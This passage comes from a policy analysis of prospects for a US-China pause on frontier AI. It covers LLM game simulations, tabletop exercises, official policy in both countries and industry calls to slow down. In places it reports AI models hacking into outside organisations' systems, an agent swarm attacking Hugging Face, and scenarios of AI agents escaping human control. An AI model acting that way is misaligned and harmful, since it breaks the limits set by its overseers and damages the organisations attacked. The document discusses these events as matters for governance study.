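The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. A model can have an average close to the human one without playing like a person. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, the humans' races covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's covered only two. Claude Opus 5 also played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas this difference in risk barely affected people.

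Instructions had an even larger effect. Describing a model's character as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The volunteers' measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. The results of simulating Washington and Beijing with language models would therefore depend heavily on how the two governments were described, and might show little else.

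It is also unclear how well such players follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the comparison, which may do better.

Pham and colleagues also reran the main regression on the original human data and got nearly identical coefficients, so the published figures follow from the data. This cannot show that a new group of people would behave the same way. They also report that, when higher-earning strategies spread by imitation, the original paper's theoretical model predicts 99% Unsafe play at the 10% maximum, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The volunteers' choices showed no drop nearly that sharp, and Fernández Domingos and Han could match the model to these choices only by adding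 a large amount of random behaviour.

In races with three to five models, it was also hard to tell whether a player's position affected its risk-taking or the reverse. When GPT-5-nano had no assigned character, it played Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt made it more willing to take risks, leaders played Unsafe more often than those behind, which Pham and colleagues think is probably because playing Unsafe helps a player get into the lead. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the human data, in which winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

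### Experts playing governments

A tabletop exercise is less controlled than an experiment but is meant to resemble real decisions more closely. Players take the roles of officials or executives, discuss what to do and announce their moves, and a facilitator tells them what happens next.

Intelligence Rising is a long-running policy game in which some players act for states, including the United States and China, and others for AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The players acting for the two governments can reach an agreement or break one during the game. Because companies have separate roles, a government can also agree to something its own developers dislike, which two-player models leave out.

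In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, the players form a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Each scenario combines an immediate threat to American security or the economy with a sign that much more powerful AI is on the way (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the group has to work out what the events mean and how the government should respond.

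Girven, writing for the RAND team, counts 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. The sessions last two hours each and add up to more than 1,400 player hours, an average of about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a total in the hundreds. Individual scenarios have been run far fewer times. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a second report from the series, draws on four sessions about a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control.

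Everyone in RAND's sessions plays on the American side, so a session can end in advice to approach Beijing but not in an agreement with it. The lack of deals therefore doesn't indicate whether a deal is possible. The sessions could still show whether experienced Americans think of negotiating in such a crisis, and what they would want first.

Two sessions of a tabletop exercise by AI Futures, a forecasting group, dealt directly with a pause. In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expected it to be in reality. That government led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans easily beat the player who represented the AI systems. In the second, the Chinese government had those qualities and considered both a global catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The AI side won easily. One person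 who played in both sessions attributed the difference to China having much less leverage than the United States.

Both scenarios stipulated that a government wanted a pause, so neither session could show whether any government would want one. They do help show what a willing government could achieve, and they suggest that a pause has better prospects if Washington seeks it than if only Beijing does. That would fit the American lead in chips and computing power, but one session of each kind is very little evidence, and different players might have reversed the result.

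### Why the outcomes are not odds

How often games end in a pause agreement depends heavily on the designers, who decide how dangerous the AI is, whether inspections work and how much each side knows. Eight agreements in ten games would therefore not show that a real one has an 80% chance. A scenario with an obvious warning disaster will probably produce more agreements than one without it. Repeating the same scenario with similar players makes the count more precise but doesn't make the scenario's assumptions more accurate. Players also don't have to live with the results, so they can make concessions or take gambles that would end a real official's career. Girven says the RAND exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction.

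Comparisons between games can be more informative than totals. If designers ran one scenario many times, half with inspections and half without, they could see whether inspections changed what the players did. The two AI Futures sessions resemble such a comparison, but each version was run only once.

A single session can be enough to reveal a possible response that American planners had not considered, however unlikely, such as an unexpected Chinese demand in reply to an American offer. Games can also expose misperception if somebody plays the other side. A facilitator can privately ask each team what it is trying to do and what it thinks its rival is trying to do, then compare the answers. An American team might limit inspections of its own facilities to protect company secrets, while the Chinese team takes the limits as proof of a hidden project. Negotiators who had seen that happen in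 a game could explain the limits before Beijing drew the same conclusion.

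## The United States: official policy and pressure at home

The Trump administration describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked the government to help slow the race, and the president refused. Officials usually cite China as the reason for not slowing down. If the administration also wants to dominate AI or dislikes regulation, no promise from Beijing would overcome those motives.

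### Dominance as a national goal

On 23 July 2025, Trump released the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* and signed orders to speed up federal permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI. The plan has "Winning the Race" on its cover, and in its opening statement Trump writes that it is a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On the plan's government website, officials argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

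In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in scientific research. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to bring government supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and federal scientific data together on one platform. Researchers would use it to train models for fields such as biotechnology and nuclear energy, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The programme is not an attempt to build superintelligence, and a cap on training compute might leave much of it untouched if its models stayed small.

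The order gives the programme no budget, and the work depends on "available appropriations", meaning whatever Congress votes. The comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore reflects the programme's ambition rather than its spending. Most of the money for frontier AI comes from companies, so a pause would threaten private investment far more than federal programmes. Trump has made that investment part of his record.

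### Military plans

In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. A month later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum, he wants "technological overmatch against every adversary" and told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, build secure computing facilities for future ones and update the rules on autonomous weapons.

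One instruction to agencies could obstruct even a voluntary pause. They must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer might therefore need the government's consent to withdraw a dangerous model. An agreement that limited only training would let the armed forces keep their current models but deny them the better ones they are preparing for.

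Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Democratic Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in such systems, but Congress has not passed them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, said in November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that the agreement would not affect the race.

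### Restrictions without a licensing law

Trump's other AI order of June 2026, on cybersecurity, set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI development or release.

In practice, officials have gone further. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The think tank calls the result a secret, de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework, and plaintiffs are suing to make it do so.

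So Washington is willing to restrict American companies without waiting for Beijing to do the same. But these were limits on release, which do not slow development. ChinaTalk expects such delays to reduce the US lead only slightly.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

Bessent argued most directly against a pause on 8 September 2026, at a Breitbart News event in Washington. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He also warned that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit quotes him as adding that neither American defences nor Israel's Iron Dome missile shield would matter then.

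The argument combines a prediction about China with a claim about how harmful losing the lead would be. It is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone and weaker against a slowdown shorter than the American lead. It does not address a joint pause. The Center for American Progress points out that Bessent's reasoning leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change the American position.

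Trump's own remarks are less clear. At the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Then, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed humans.

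Reports differ on whether the word was "globalist" or "robust". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) also has "globalist", but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which cites White House pool reports, has "robust", as does Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The difference matters because opposing globalist regulation would leave room for strict American rules, while opposing robust regulation would rule them out but might still allow a weak international agreement.

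That word is not the only evidence of the administration's hostility to international rules. At a summit in India in February, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already spoken of the "rejection of global governance" of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump sounded more open. Frudd quotes him as saying that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He said he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". These remarks are compatible if he means safety rules that do not slow development. A pause agreement would, almost by definition, destroy more value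 than he says he would accept.

### Belief and convenience

Officials may believe the race argument, use it to defend policies they want for other reasons, or both. How they act when the argument conflicts with something else they want shows more about whether they believe it than their speeches do.

Some of the administration's conduct suggests that it believes it is in a race with China. It keeps Nvidia's best chips from China, and in November it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting them in other countries, although both steps cost American companies sales. When the Action Plan came out, The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

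Other decisions fit less well with the view that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory. Washington still licenses sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip to China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous, yet the Center for American Progress reports that the release framework exempts Chinese models that anyone can download, and that American technology companies had resisted action against them. Neither decision gives China the lead, but they suggest that commercial pressure can outweigh concern about the race.

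The argument also seems to have other uses. Bloomberg, in a report on the Breitbart event carried by The Straits Times, judged that Bessent's warnings were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Bessent also complained at the event that the companies building the largest data centres had explained AI badly to the public. Trump had said in late August that the backlash against data centres risked giving China the upper hand. Industry has adopted the same language. In a statement included in the American Presidency Project, the American Innovators Network, a lobby for smaller technology companies, praises the Action Plan as a way to counter China's influence.

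Several objections to a pause would still apply even if China stopped too. Bessent told a House committee that large AI developers must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules that govern them, because this would stop innovation (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as warning that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The first two of those harms do not depend on China, and neither does Trump's concern for trillions of dollars.

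Bessent's statement about pausing fits what the formal models call a trust dilemma, in which the United States races because it expects China to, while the goal of unchallenged dominance fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States would race even if China did not. Washington could show which is closer to its real position by saying what it would do if China agreed to verified limits, but it has not yet done so publicly.

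### The industry asks for a slowdown

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people signed. The letter warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not specify how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

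The same month, both companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside organisations' systems. The Center for American Progress says the companies paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards, and had largely resumed by early September. The pauses show that a developer can stop for a while when it fears its own system, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would stay stopped while a rival continued. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, under which American companies risk prosecution if they agree with each other to hold back products. If so, the companies need government permission even for a domestic slowdown.

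On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". As reasons to slow down, he cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the July attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that slowing down was worth it and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted international coordination from the government.

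Trump answered two days later, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president and that the country already had one (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

The charge of self-interest deserves some weight, because a slowdown that applied equally to everyone could protect today's leaders from smaller competitors. But these companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that sets out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company with those plans has much more to lose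 from a real halt than from calling for one that the government has already ruled out, so the essays and endorsements are weaker evidence than the weeks of lost training.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

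The companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will check it too, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, though they plan to meet regularly to set standards.

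None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord might still help a later agreement, since outside auditors already working inside the companies could also check compliance with a cap. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

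### Congress and public opinion

Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. A few members want much more regulation. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the danger of losing control of such systems.

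Polls suggest that the public is closer to Ansari than to Trump, although the results depend on the question. Roussel and colleagues collect three:

| Question | Result among Americans |
|---|---|
| Should developers hold off on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable? (Future of Life Institute) | 64% agreed |
| Should there be a six-month pause on AI development, as a 2023 open letter proposed? | about 60% in favour |
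| Are you concerned that AI could cause human extinction? (YouGov, 2023) | 43% at least somewhat concerned |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported its finding. The 64% agreed to a condition that is hard to oppose, since few people want AI that can't be controlled. A six-month pause is a more concrete demand, yet almost as many people supported it. If the samples were comparable, at least a sixth of Americans wanted that pause without being even somewhat worried about extinction, so they must have had other reasons.

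These figures do not measure support for a treaty with China, or for a pause that China refused to join. Bessent's argument is about a pause without China, so someone in the 64% could still agree with him. A pollster could test how much China's participation matters by telling half of a sample that China would pause too and the other half that it would not.

### Ratifying a treaty and keeping it

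If a president negotiated a pause treaty, ratification would require the consent of two thirds of the senators present under the Constitution, or 67 if all 100 voted. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so the treaty would need votes from both parties. In 1999, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got only 48 votes.

Presidents often avoid this hurdle by making agreements on their own authority, but their successors can leave those just as easily. Barack Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a vote on ratification, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. AI policy has already changed in the same way, with Trump's June memorandum replacing one President Biden had issued on the same subject.

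Ratification would not fully solve the problem. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. The Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to settle the matter when members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. A 20-year pause would span five presidential elections, and in any of them voters could elect someone who had promised to leave. Beijing would have to consider this before giving up anything it could not quickly rebuild.

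A president would probably also need new powers to stop American companies from training models, since the June order on cybersecurity creates none. Congress could grant them in an ordinary law, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate rather than the 67 needed for a treaty. Such a law could also make the pause harder to undo. A later president who withdrew from the treaty would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the limits at home, unless Congress had tied the law to the treaty.

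## China: official policy and the dispute over whether it is racing

Bessent's argument against a pause depends on his prediction that China would not stop. In September 2026 reporters twice asked China's Foreign Ministry about the American calls for a slowdown, and the ministry neither confirmed nor contradicted that prediction. Chinese leaders promote AI as a source of economic growth and military strength, and also insist that humans must control it. Analysts disagree over whether China is racing to build superintelligence or mainly trying to put AI to use. If it mainly wants to use AI, it would give up less in a pause than Americans often assume.

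### The Foreign Ministry's reply

A Reuters reporter first raised the issue with China's Foreign Ministry on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). The reporter noted that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower frontier development, and that Amodei considered a Chinese advantage a risk to American security. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that AI mattered to all humanity and that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development". He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, but did not mention the speed of development.

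Some newspapers still reported a refusal. Vedomosti's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says in its headline that China rejected the calls. But the reporter had asked about two subjects, and Guo seems mainly to have answered the one about China as a threat. The state-run Legal Daily's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) describes the question as being about American companies' claims that Chinese AI threatens the United States, and leaves out the slowdown. The state-run Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* mentions both subjects.

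In Chinese, Guo criticised people who spread "threat narratives", and Global Times used the same phrase in English. The ministry's English translation uses "fear-mongering", which sounds more like a dismissal of the fear of AI itself.

Bloomberg then asked the ministry to clarify its answer and say how it assessed AI's risks, including biological weapons. The written reply appears in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Guo said AI was developing "at an incredible speed", which made it all the more important "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

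Beijing therefore acknowledged the danger that worried Amodei but did not say whether anyone should slow down. According to Vedomosti, Bloomberg judged that the Chinese authorities show no readiness to slow down voluntarily. That is consistent with everything Guo said, but it does not show how Beijing would respond to an offer of mutual limits.

### Plans and money

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, adopted a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, traces later policy back to that plan in a collection of essays from Tsinghua University (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). He says policies from 2022 to 2025 focused on building computing networks and finding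 uses for AI, and a January 2026 policy promoted AI in manufacturing.

The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets without building anything close to superintelligence.

State spending is harder to determine because the money passes through national funds, local governments, state banks and subsidies. The third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Both funds are to invest this money over several years, and the chip fund serves the whole semiconductor industry, so neither total shows how much will go to training frontier models.

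Chinese companies pay for much of the country's AI development. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. As in the United States, a pause would threaten private investment as well as government plans.

### Safety rules and military use

On the weekend of Amodei's essay, China's internet regulator published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. According to EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026), Chen called AI a new arena of "rivalry between great powers" and wanted a "security barrier" around it. He asked for closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and civilian and military applications. Close supervision of computing infrastructure would make a cap on training easier to enforce, although Chen asked for "healthy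 and orderly" development rather than a cap.

A day later the authorities released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which classifies risks and recommends technical and administrative measures against them. Vedomosti reports that the regulator warned in it of larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks. China also has binding rules, which since 2023 have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo security assessments if their services can influence public opinion. They exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they largely do not cover training.

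Beijing would probably face fewer legal obstacles than Washington if it decided to stop its own companies from training AI models. In November 2020, for example, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Foreign governments would still have to find out whether officials had enforced an order to stop training, which is harder in a country without an independent press or courts.

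Military policy gives China another reason to keep developing AI. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian writes that Xi has repeatedly called for the "intelligentization" of the armed forces, which are supposed to be largely modernised by 2035. Qi thinks neither China nor the United States is willing to make the first concession on military AI. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend (Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, 2026).

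Officials also demand human control of AI. In March a Defence Ministry spokesperson said that humans must control all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was responding to reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi, meeting Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

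A government could apply that principle to weapons while still training ever larger models. Taken literally, though, the principle would also rule out building a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control. An American negotiator could use Xi's phrase as a starting point, but he was talking about guarding against safety risks and did not propose a limit on development.

### The dispute over China's aims

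People who think China is racing often point to its companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said his company aims to build AGI. Chinese models now trail American ones by months, despite restrictions on chips. The state funds part of this work and aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

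The other side argues that Americans see China as racing because they are racing themselves. Lu argues that the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal and concentrates resources in a few companies to reach it. He says China treats advanced AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy, and that its strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes in the same collection that the language of "winning the AI race" dominates many policy discussions in Washington.

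Lu overstates the contrast between the two countries. The readout of an April 2023 Politburo meeting called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, although it can also mean general-purpose AI. Lu counts the Genesis Mission as part of the American push for AGI, but that programme mostly concerns scientific research. He also writes of "China's pathway toward AGI", so he disagrees with those who say China is racing more about how it is pursuing AGI than about whether it is.

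Open-weight release, which lets anyone download and run a model, is better evidence for his side. A government that expected AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have good reason to keep its best models secret. Moonshot has instead released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in Global Times, presents the model as an example of the domestic strength on which China's role in governance rests. But open release also makes commercial sense for a company that is behind, because it attracts users and puts pressure on the leaders' prices, and the company can keep its next model closed if it catches up.

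Adoption figures have a similar weakness. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In the week to 6 September, Chinese models handled 56.7 trillion of the service's 115 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process), leading American models for the 19th week in a row. The figures exclude developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They show that Chinese companies are good at finding users, which those companies would want whether or not China is racing.

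Statements by company heads are weak evidence too. Wu had customers and investors to impress, and he does not decide what the state wants.

### Evidence that would settle it

China's shortage of chips makes the two accounts hard to tell apart. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). With a fifth of the United States' computing power, China might concentrate on applications even if it badly wanted superintelligence.

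If Chinese companies got many more chips and put most of them into ever larger training runs and automating AI research, that would support the racing account, whereas using them mainly to serve customers would support Lu's. Other evidence of racing would be the government taking chips from several companies for one secret project, or companies no longer releasing their best models once they had caught up. Total spending cannot settle the dispute, because the same data centres can train models and serve customers.

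For a pause agreement, the narrower question is what China would give up in return for American restraint. Washington could test this by proposing a mutual cap on training that left existing models in use. If Beijing mainly wants AI adoption, it should find such a cap fairly easy to accept. How easy would depend on the level, however, and MIRI's proposed limit would rule out training runs as large as those Chinese companies have already done.

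### The fear of being frozen in second place

Even a government that took the dangers seriously might refuse a pause that left it permanently behind. If both countries stopped training tomorrow, the United States would still have better models than China and about five times as much computing power in large clusters. If it also kept its export controls and the agreement did not limit chips, American companies could keep accumulating hardware during the pause, leaving China further behind when training resumed.

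Other kinds of pause would be better for China. Under a common ceiling, Chinese developers could catch up to the permitted level while American ones waited there. If the ceiling were below what both had already reached, neither could use a new model to get ahead. Beijing should therefore object most to a halt that stops each country where it stands, or to a slowdown by equal proportions, and least to a low ceiling for everyone. Inspections would not remove this fear, because China could remain behind even if both sides kept the agreement.

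Amodei's essay gave Beijing reason to be suspicious. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and called for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). According to OhmyNews, he also wanted action against chip smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

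The timing made it look worse. On 8 September, four days before the essay appeared, three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted on it, but also said it was ready for constructive talks on AI. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry both objected.

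Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that from Beijing's perspective the obvious question was what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to frontier computing power. American officials could reply that they need the controls because there is no agreement. But if they offer to relax the controls only after China has paused AI development, Beijing has to give up its chance to catch up before it receives anything in return.

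OhmyNews concludes that China objects to American companies setting the speed limit for AI development rather than to having one. Guo's appeals to multilateralism fit that reading. But if that were China's only objection, it could propose its own limit, and Guo did not offer one in either reply. An American proposal that combined a shared limit with access to chips would show whether Beijing's main objection is fear of being frozen in its current position. If Beijing refused, it would more likely be because it wanted to lead or did not trust Washington to keep the agreement.

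### Scientists, companies and the public

Some Chinese scientists have been more specific than their government. In May 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who moved to Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In March 2024 Zhang and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, met Western colleagues in Beijing and joined them in proposing several "red lines". One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Enforcing this would restrict automated AI research, a measure American advocates of a slowdown also suggest.

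The scientists signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit the Chinese government to anything. The signatures do show that prominent people in Chinese AI share the concern and can say so publicly.

Experts closer to foreign policy propose more modest steps. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. Xiao, who has taken part in such talks, says many experts on both sides have similar worries. She recommends better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to agree on ways to classify and assess risks, starting with subjects less sensitive than nuclear weapons, but neither expert proposes limits on training.

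Chinese companies have mostly promised to manage risks rather than to stop development. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary commitments on safety testing and related measures. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, came closer to promising a pause in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, it joined American and other companies in agreeing not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its severe risks below certain thresholds. But the companies would set the thresholds themselves, and nobody can compel them to keep the promise.

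The surveys that get the most attention suggest that the Chinese public views AI favourably. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and it cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. More importantly for a pause, the question was about products, and someone who likes a translation app might still want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

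### The United Nations and China's own organisation

Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and invited all 193 member states. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked help with building AI capacity as their top priority, while most other groups ranked safety first. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year mandate, and its co-chairs deliberately avoid recommending policies.

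The dialogue could publicise an agreement, and the panel could inform one, but neither can impose limits or send inspectors. The Security Council could make a pause binding on every member state, but the United States and China both have vetoes, so they would first have to agree. The Trump administration's rejection of global governance makes this route unlikely for now.

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The signatories come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*), so the United States is not among them. Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to cooperate on innovation and give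 developing countries a greater voice.

Washington would be very unlikely to let a Chinese-led organisation inspect American data centres, so WAICO is a poor host for a pause between the United States and China. It might be more useful once the two countries had agreed on limits, when it could offer its members training or access to computing power in return for observing those limits.

Beijing is willing to discuss AI governance outside the UN. On 28 September Guo called the new government dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But China also says AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026), and Sun denies that cooperation with Washington would create a "G2". These positions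 would make it awkward for Beijing to accept MIRI's proposal for a council of two.

Sun suggests a way around this for the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, which the United States and China have already accepted. The two would first persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and could then take it to the UN. Governments could use the same sequence for a pause, with Washington and Beijing setting the limits and other states joining later.

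## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

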